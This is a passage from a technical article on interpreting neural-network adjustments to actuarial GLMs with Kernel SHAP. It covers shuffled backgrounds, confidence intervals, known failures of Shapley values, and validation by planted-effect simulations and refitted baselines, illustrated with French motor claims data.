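φ₀ is zero. For a driver aged 18 to 20, knowing only the age gives an expected adjustment of −$20, because half of the background rows have a low level. Knowing only that the level is high gives 0. Age therefore subtracts $20 when it comes first and adds $20 when it comes second, so its attribution is zero and bonus-malus gets the full $20. For drivers aged 21 to 24 all the signs are reversed, and age again gets zero. For drivers of 25 or over, every attribution is zero.

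Age therefore has an importance of exactly zero across the real portfolio, with no sampling error. But only age separates the drivers who pay $20 more from those who pay $20 less. A network with only the bonus-malus level as input would give both groups the same adjustment.

A real network is unlikely to produce such an exact cancellation by accident, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues had to search for theirs with a linear program. Partial cancellation is more plausible, and it would make a feature look less important than it is.

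### Shuffling the columns

As a remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before running Kernel SHAP. This keeps each feature's distribution but breaks the links between features, so the shuffled data include all the combinations that hybrid rows can contain. The analyst then explains the shuffled rows, using them as the background too, and averages the absolute attributions as before.

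In the example, an eighth of the shuffled rows describe drivers aged 18 to 20 with a low level, and age gets −$40 for them. Another eighth describe drivers aged 21 to 24 with a low level, and age gets +$40. The importance of age rises from 0 to $10, which equals the importance of bonus-malus.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's exact attributions are zero at every such combination only if the model's output there doesn't depend on the feature. They first split Shapley's formula into two weighted averages, one over coalitions after feature j has joined and one over the same coalitions before it joins. The attribution is the first average minus the second. The second can't depend on j's value, because j is unknown in all of those coalitions. If the attribution is zero everywhere, the two averages are equal, so the first doesn't depend on j's value either. The hard part is showing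 that the same is then true of the model. They prove that one can always recover the model from its first average, and that if this average doesn't depend on j, neither does the recovered model. The recovery uses every combination of feature values, so checking only real customers isn't enough.

They also prove a version for scores that are small but not zero. For a model with p features whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, if the importance of a feature on the shuffled distribution is at most ε, some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below p²ε. A similar bound applies to the scores Kernel SHAP computes, with an extra term for how far they are from the values they would approach with unlimited data. This second bound is unusual because it doesn't require Kernel SHAP's estimates to be close to the true Shapley values.

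The bound is too loose to use as a cut-off for the French claims data. With 18 features, p² is 324. Suppose the adjustments span $1,000 and the analyst will accept a typical error of $50, or 0.05 after rescaling. The squared error is then 0.0025. Dividing by 324 and converting back to dollars gives a largest permitted importance of less than one cent. For a feature with an importance of $1, the bound guarantees only that the typical error is at most about $570. This guarantee is useless because predicting the middle of the range for everyone is never off by more than $500.

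The guarantee also applies to the mean squared error over shuffled rows, and the error for real customers can be larger. In the example, each real group is twice as common in the portfolio as in the shuffled data, so the mean squared error for real customers could be twice as large. With many closely related features, the ratio could be far higher.

The theorem justifies shuffling more than it justifies any particular threshold. An analyst can use shuffled scores to find out whether the network uses a feature at all, and report them alongside scores from real policies, which better describe how much the feature affects actual customers. Categorical features need to be shuffled before they are encoded, or the rows will include policies in two regions at once. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for eliminating features. For a DRN, the obvious one is to retrain the network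 without the feature and compare the two networks on new data.

### Confidence intervals for importance

An importance score is an average over a sample of policies, so it should come with a confidence interval. How hard the interval is to compute depends on what the score is meant to measure.

If the question is about one fitted network, an ordinary confidence interval is enough, because the function that produces the adjustments is known. Suppose a feature's absolute attributions average $20 over 441 test policies, with a standard deviation of $30. The standard error is 30/√441, or about $1.43, and the 95% interval runs from about $17.20 to $22.80. This interval accounts for the choice of test policies, but it assumes that the attributions are accurate and the background sample is fixed. It does not account for how this average would change if the insurer retrained the network.

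In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) address the harder question of how important a feature is in the true relationship between the features and the average outcome. That relationship is unknown, so the analyst has to estimate it with a model, and the model's errors carry over to the importance score. Simply averaging the model's absolute or squared attributions gives a valid confidence interval only if the model improves with more data faster than is generally possible.

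Their remedy is easiest to see for squared attributions. Let φ(X) be the estimated attribution for a policy with features X, and μ the estimated regression function. For a second policy with features X′ and outcome Y′, let ψ(X, X′) be the attribution for the first policy with the second as the only background row. Each pair of policies then contributes

φ(X)² + 2φ(X) · [ψ(X, X′) − φ(X)] + α(X′) · [Y′ − μ(X′)]

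Suppose the true attribution is $10 but the estimate is $11, so its square is 121 instead of 100. If μ is right, the single-row attributions average $10, and the middle term averages 2 · 11 · (10 − 11) = −22. Adding this term gives 99, which reduces the error from 21 to 1. The last term corrects for mistakes in μ by comparing its predictions with actual outcomes, using a weight α that the analyst also has to estimate. Averaging over all pairs gives an estimate that is approximately normal in large samples, so the analyst can compute a standard confidence interval.

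The mean absolute attribution is harder to work with because the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, where many attributions may lie. Whitehouse and colleagues replace |φ| with the smooth function |φ| · tanh(β|φ|), which is close to |φ| except near zero. As the sample grows, β must increase quickly enough for the difference between the two functions to vanish, but more slowly than the square root of the sample size. Squared attributions are simpler to use when the analyst has a choice.

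Whitehouse and colleagues do not discuss adjustments, but their method should extend to them. If the analyst fits the GLM on separate data and subtracts its prediction from each outcome, the unknown relationship becomes the true correction to the GLM's mean. The interval then describes a feature's importance in that correction, not in the network's adjustment. Comparing the two importances could be informative, for example when a heavy mean penalty has kept the network close to the GLM. The method doesn't cover adjustments to quantiles.

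One of two conditions on its use in insurance is that real policies must include every kind of feature combination that hybrid rows can contain. The French motor data violate this condition because they include no driver under 25 at bonus-malus level 50. Treating age and bonus-malus as one player would remove that particular violation.

Features that have no effect cause the other difficulty. Their estimated variance shrinks towards zero along with the score, and the usual normal approximation fails. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for the variance, which keeps the interval valid but can make it wider than necessary. They leave a general test of whether a feature matters as an open problem, so an interval that includes zero is not a sound reason to drop a feature from the network.

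## Testing an explanation before relying on it

An analyst who evaluates every coalition and uses the whole portfolio as the background can still draw a wrong conclusion from the attributions. Exact Shapley values do not show that a feature with a large attribution was necessary for the adjustment, that changing the feature would change the adjustment, or that the adjustment improved the prediction. The analyst has to check these separately, using new data, simulated data and a refitted baseline model.

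### Credit for an irrelevant feature

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the input's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that has no unnecessary members.

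One of their examples is a decision tree with four features, each 0 or 1, and an output of 0 or 1. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the tree returns 0. Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 at 0 guarantees this output, and every other sufficient set contains these three features, so feature 1 is irrelevant. The value function averages the tree's output over all the values that the unknown features could take, with every combination equally likely:

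| Known features | Average output | Average if feature 1 is also known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 and 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, learning that feature 1 is 0 doubles the average output. Across all coalitions, such increases outweigh any decreases, and feature 1 gets a positive attribution of at least 1/48.

The same thing happens in the motor insurer's adjustment, which raises predictions only for young city drivers. Country drivers get an adjustment of zero whatever their age. Yet for a young country driver, Kernel SHAP attributes +3.75 claims per 1,000 policies to age and −11.25 to location.

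Conversely, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) demonstrates that a relevant feature can have an attribution of exactly zero, as age did in the earlier example of drivers aged 18 to 20. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can rank above relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. These results don't establish how often such failures occur in trained models. The second paper leaves the question of which functions have these problems to future research.

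### What "relevant" means

One reply is that Shapley values were not designed to measure this kind of relevance. The dummy axiom guarantees zero only for a feature that never changes the value of any coalition. Feature 1 does affect the tree's output elsewhere, since the output is 1 for (0, 0, 0, 1) and 0 for (1, 0, 0, 1). For the young country driver, the +3.75 means that young drivers tend to get larger adjustments than average, and the attribution of location more than cancels this. This is true, but a customer who hears that age "contributed" may wrongly conclude that an older driver at the same address would have had a different adjustment.

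The result also depends on the value function. Suppose v(S) is 1 if coalition S guarantees the tree's output and 0 otherwise. Adding an irrelevant feature never makes an insufficient set sufficient, so the feature is a dummy player and gets zero. In the example, features 2, 3 and 4 get 1/3 each. The criticism therefore applies to the usual value functions, which average the model's output, rather than to Shapley's formula. Switching from a marginal to a conditional value function would not help here, because the tree's features are independent.

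To explain adjustments with a value function based on guarantees, the analyst would have to choose a tolerance, such as $5, because almost any change in a feature alters a neural network's output by a few cents. A single exception also breaks a guarantee, even if it is an impossible customer like the 20-year-old at bonus-malus level 50, whereas averages are less sensitive to one strange prediction. It seems best to keep the usual attributions as a description of how the adjustment differs from the average, and to check any claim about necessity by changing the feature and rerunning both models.

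### Predicting the effect of a change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a broader result for any method that, like SHAP, is complete and linear. A complete method satisfies the efficiency axiom. With a linear method, if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would have alone.

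Bilodeau and colleagues show that no rule based only on the attributions can guarantee better results than guessing at whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "raise" with probability q is right with probability q for increasing models and 1 − q for decreasing ones, so guessing always gives two probabilities that add up to 1. The same limit applies to deciding whether the output responds to the feature at all.

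The result has three main conditions:

- The feature is continuous around the input, and its range extends beyond the window of changes that the user cares about.
- The background sample includes values of the feature outside this window.
- The models under consideration are flexible enough to behave in either way inside the window and to bend freely outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

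A small example shows why these conditions matter. We explain the adjustment for a 40-year-old driver, and the background contains equal numbers of drivers aged 30 and 50. Two networks make the following adjustments, in dollars, with straight lines in between:

| Age | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Second network | 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

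For both networks, φ₀ is $10 and the attribution to age is +$10. But one more year of age raises the adjustment by $2 in the first network and lowers it by $2 in the second. The attribution depends on the networks' outputs at ages 30, 40 and 50, which don't determine the slope at 40.

The theorem applies to a CANN with a frozen GLM because its link-scale adjustment is the output of a neural network. The DRN's penalties make sharp bends less likely but do not rule them out. Only three of the 18 features in the French claims data are continuous, although Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that attributions from a typical trained network are useless for this purpose. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also find failures on average, in theory for random polynomial models and in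 experiments on eight standard datasets.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For the 40-year-old, the analyst can run both models at every age from 35 to 45, which takes 22 predictions and shows directly how the adjustment changes with age. The analyst should still avoid impossible combinations, such as an age too low for the driver's years of experience.

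### A smaller role in the DRN paper

In the preprint, Avanzi and colleagues listed interpretability as one of the DRN's two main benefits. This included splitting a prediction into the baseline's part and the network's part, as a practical way to find improvements to the baseline. In the 2026 version, they put more weight on comparing the two predicted distributions directly, move the Kernel SHAP analysis to an appendix and call it a supplementary tool. Besides noting the independence assumption, they now warn that even exact Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features, citing Marques-Silva and Huang.

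They argue that these limits make the baseline more valuable, because the penalties keep the DRN close to a model that people trust. When an adjustment is large, as it was for the real policyholder, plotting the two distributions shows what changed without requiring a value function. The plot doesn't show which features were responsible, so there is still a reason to use Kernel SHAP and to test its results.

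### Does the adjustment improve predictions?

An actuary should not change a price or a GLM because of an adjustment that makes predictions worse. The analyst should therefore first compare both models on data that neither has seen, using the same output that the explanation covers. For the mean, Avanzi and colleagues report the root mean squared error, or RMSE. For the 90% quantile, they use the quantile loss, which charges 0.9 for each dollar by which a claim exceeds the predicted quantile and 0.1 for each dollar by which it falls short. Lower is better for both:

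| Test data | Measure | GLM | CANN | DRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated claims | RMSE | 1.0033 | 1.0033 | 1.0036 |
| Simulated claims | 90% quantile loss | 0.2085 | 0.2092 | 0.2061 |
| French claims (thousands) | RMSE | 4.3206 | 4.1682 | 4.1856 |
| French claims (thousands) | 90% quantile loss | 0.9060 | 0.9123 | 0.8623 |

On the simulated claims, the DRN reduced the quantile loss by 1.2% but did not improve the mean predictions. The attributions therefore explain a quantile adjustment that helped and a mean adjustment that had no overall benefit. On the French claims, the DRN improved the mean predictions by 3.1% and the quantile loss by 4.8%. The CANN predicted the mean slightly better than the DRN but had a worse quantile loss than the GLM.

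The French test set has only 441 claims, and Avanzi and colleagues advise caution about results from a single split. The GLM's RMSE was 5.2262 on the validation data and 4.3206 on the test data, a difference nearly seven times the DRN's improvement. A paired comparison is more precise because both models are evaluated on the same claims. The analyst subtracts the GLM's squared error from the DRN's for each claim and averages the differences. Here the average is −1.15, in squared thousands. If the differences had a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of the average would be 0.95, and the improvement could easily be due to chance.

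Avanzi and colleagues instead use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which assesses the typical difference rather than the average difference. The two can favour different models. On the simulated data, the test favoured the DRN over the CANN for squared error (p < 0.001), although the CANN had the lower RMSE. Premiums have to cover the average claim, so the average difference is more useful to an insurer.

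Avanzi and colleagues also repeated the French comparison on 100 random splits. Only the mixture density network had a better average rank than the DRN for the mean and the quantile. This is stronger evidence that the architecture works, but ranks do not show how large the improvement is. The repeated runs used a mean penalty of 0.005, about a tenth of the penalty in the DRN that produced the published explanations.

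The network's adjustments can improve predictions overall but make them worse for some groups of policies. *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks*, by Havrylenko and Heger, recommends a double lift plot, which can reveal these groups. The analyst sorts the test policies by the ratio of the adjusted prediction to the baseline prediction, groups policies with similar ratios, and compares each group's observed claims with both models' predictions. If the network raised predictions by 20% in one group, the observed claims there should also be about 20% above the baseline predictions.

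Havrylenko and Heger summarise the plot by averaging the gaps between observed and predicted claim frequencies, weighted by the time insured. On French motor policies, the average gap was 0.0326 claims a year for the GLM and 0.0067 for their best CANN. This is a large improvement, given an overall frequency of about 0.10, and measuring it requires only the policies' claims and the models' predictions, not attributions.

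### Recovering a planted adjustment

Real claims never reveal the correct attributions, but simulated claims can. The analyst plants an adjustment and checks whether the explanation recovers it:

1. Keep the features of real policies, so that the links between features are realistic.
2. Multiply the baseline model's predictions by a chosen factor, such as 1.2 for young city drivers, and simulate claims from the results.
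3. Train the network on these claims with the baseline model frozen. Refitting the baseline would let its coefficients absorb part of the planted effect, which would change the right answer.
4. Explain both the planted adjustment and the network's adjustment, using the same background rows and coalitions.

The analyst knows exactly which features the planted adjustment uses, so explaining that adjustment tests the software and the value function. Comparing this explanation with the network's then shows how well the network learned the adjustment.

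Suppose the planted adjustment is x₂, but the network learns 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are standardised with a correlation of 0.8. At the input (1, 1), the exact marginal attributions to x₁ and x₂ are 0 and 1 for the planted adjustment but 0.3 and 0.7 for the network's. Kernel SHAP has described the network correctly, but 30% of the network's adjustment at this input comes from x₁, which has no effect on the planted adjustment. This error would be hard to detect from accuracy alone, because the mean squared error is only 3.6% of the variance of the planted adjustment.

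A test with no planted effect is also useful. If the analyst simulates claims from the baseline model, any adjustment the network learns from them is noise. Suppose the analyst does this 20 times and a feature's importance in the real data exceeds its importance in all 20 simulations. If the baseline were correct, the chance of this would be 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the simulated claims vary less than real ones, the test will underestimate the noise.

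Avanzi and colleagues could run a similar check in their simulation, where they know the true distribution at every input. They could use Kernel SHAP to explain the true 90% quantile minus the GLM's, then compare the results with the DRN's attributions of −0.032 and +0.019. They compare only the distributions.

Havrylenko and Heger ran a known-answer test on a non-SHAP method of finding out what a network has learned. They simulated two million policies with ten features. The logarithm of the true claim frequency included two interactions, 0.5 · x₄ · x₅ and 0.125 · x₅² · x₆, which they left out of the GLM. They then trained a CANN and used its weights to score every pair of features.

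The score is a sum over the neurons in the first hidden layer. Each neuron contributes the smaller of the two features' absolute weights, multiplied by a measure of the neuron's influence on the output. For example, a neuron with weights of 0.5 and 2 and an influence of 3 contributes 1.5. A neuron contributes nothing unless it uses both features, because otherwise the smaller weight is zero.

The two missing interactions came first and second, with scores of 70.0 and 37.3. But x₄ and x₆, which do not interact in the true model, came a close third with 34.8, probably because both interact with x₅. Without knowing the true model, nobody could tell from the scores that only the first two interactions were real. A slower method, Friedman's H-statistic applied to boosted trees, separated the real pairs from the others more clearly when it used 10,000 policies. It gave the real pairs 0.85 and 0.22,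 and every other pair at most 0.016. With 100,000 policies, however, it gave the value 1 to some pairs that do not interact. A planted adjustment can expose similar problems in Kernel SHAP before an actuary acts on its results.

### Adding the missing term

If the network has found a real gap in the GLM, adding the right term should make the GLM more accurate on new data and leave the network less to correct. In the motor insurer's case, the actuary would add a term of 0.182 for young city drivers. The GLM would then predict 0.18 claims for them, and the network term would fall to zero.

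The actuary should choose the term on one part of the data and test it on another, because a GLM can reproduce the noise in a network's adjustment as easily as the real effects. The actuary should then retrain the network on the new baseline with the same settings and penalties. A simple measure of the remaining adjustment is the root mean square of the difference between the logarithms of the adjusted and baseline predictions. For the four equal groups, it is 0.091 before the change and 0 afterwards.

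A better baseline may not improve the adjusted model. In another simulation, Avanzi and colleagues trained DRNs on two gamma GLMs, one with both features and one with none. With 12,000 training claims, the GLMs had RMSEs of 4.068 and 4.161, respectively, while the DRNs had 2.7343 and 2.7341. The network fully compensated for the poorer baseline. With a better baseline, the GLM should therefore capture more and the network should correct less, so the GLM's accuracy is the one to monitor.

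Havrylenko and Heger come closest to carrying out this test. For each highly ranked pair of features, they fit what they call a mini-GLM, which keeps the original GLM's predictions fixed and estimates only the new term. On their simulated data, this took about seven seconds per term. They then added the best term to the GLM, refitted it and repeated the search. The deviance on test data was:

| Model | Test deviance |
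|---|---|
| Original GLM | 0.3314 |
| With x₄ · x₅ | 0.3134 |
| With x₄ · x₅ and x₅ · x₆ | 0.3134 |
| With x₄ · x₅ and x₅² · x₆ | 0.3104 |
| CANN built on the original GLM | 0.3049 |

Adding one term to the GLM closed 68% of the gap between it and the CANN. When the CANN was retrained on the improved GLM, the pair x₄ and x₅ was no longer among the five strongest, as one would hope. The paper does not report how much the adjustments shrank overall.

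The third row shows that a term can fail the test even when the interaction is real. x₅ and x₆ do interact, but the product x₅ · x₆ has the wrong shape because it changes sign when x₅ goes from 1 to −1, while the true term has the same value at both. The deviance fell only after x₅ was squared. If a suggested term does not help, the actuary should try other shapes before deciding that the network was wrong. A dependence plot of the link-scale attributions can help show which shapes to try.

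The results for the real French policies are less convincing. The CANN lowered the test deviance from 0.3749 to 0.3636, while Havrylenko and Heger's mini-GLMs for the ten strongest pairs all had a test deviance of 0.3696. Ten different interactions are unlikely to bring identical gains, so most of the improvement probably came from something the fits had in common. The choice of term also depended on the criterion. Bonus-malus level with region was best by the Akaike information criterion, while vehicle age with fuel type was best by the Bayesian criterion, which penalises extra coefficients more heavily. The network's highest-scoring pair, vehicle age with bonus-malus level, was not the best by either criterion.

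### Turning SHAP values into coefficients

Gawłowski and Wang (2025), in *Interpretable Boosted GLM*, use SHAP values to correct the GLM's coefficients separately for each policy. Their interpretable boosted linear model, or IBLM, multiplies a GLM's prediction by a correction from boosted trees, which play the part of the neural network. On the link scale, the correction is a sum of SHAP values. Dividing each numerical feature's SHAP value by the feature's value gives a change in its coefficient:

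corrected coefficient = βⱼ + φⱼ / xⱼ

For one policy, the GLM predicted 0.2942 claims a year and the trees multiplied this by 0.3784, which gives 0.1114. The car was two years old, and its age had a SHAP value of −0.588, so the coefficient for vehicle age changed by −0.588/2 = −0.294, from −0.060 to −0.354. Gawłowski and Wang note that the policy had no claims, so the correction went in the right direction. This is weak evidence, since most policies have no claims and any reduction would pass the same test on those policies.

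Their results for the whole test set are much stronger:

| Model | Poisson deviance | Improvement on a constant prediction |
|---|---|---|
| GLM | 1.3606 | 4.15% |
| IBLM | 1.2475 | 12.12% |
| Boosted trees alone | 1.2386 | 12.74% |

These figures show that the adjustment helps, but they do not test the corrected coefficients. Multiplying each coefficient change by the feature's value gives back the SHAP value, and the SHAP values add up to the trees' output. The predictions would therefore be equally accurate however the SHAP values divided that output among the features.

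A known-answer test shows a problem with the division. Suppose a GLM's coefficient for some feature is too low by 0.1 and the trees learn exactly this, so the right correction is 0.1 for everybody. If the feature averages 5 and does not interact with the others, its SHAP value is 0.1 · (x − 5):

| Feature value | SHAP value | Coefficient change from the formula | Correct change |
|---|---|---|---|
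| 1 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The formula divides a distance from the average by a distance from zero, so it gives the wrong sign below the average and makes a constant correction appear to vary with the feature. Gawłowski and Wang take such variation as evidence of a nonlinear effect, which would be a mistake here. The slope of the SHAP values is a better guide. The values rise by 0.90 between feature values of 1 and 10, or 0.1 per unit, which is the correct change.

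Gawłowski and Wang suggest using the corrections to improve the GLM, for example by splitting driver age into three bands. They also find the largest corrections to the vehicle-age coefficient among the newest cars that run on regular petrol. Havrylenko and Heger's search likewise selected the interaction between vehicle age and fuel type under the Bayesian criterion, and the H-statistic ranked it first. All three results come from the same French motor data, but they rely on different models and measures, so this interaction is the best candidate for a new term. Neither paper reports how much adding it improves a fully refitted GLM on new policies.
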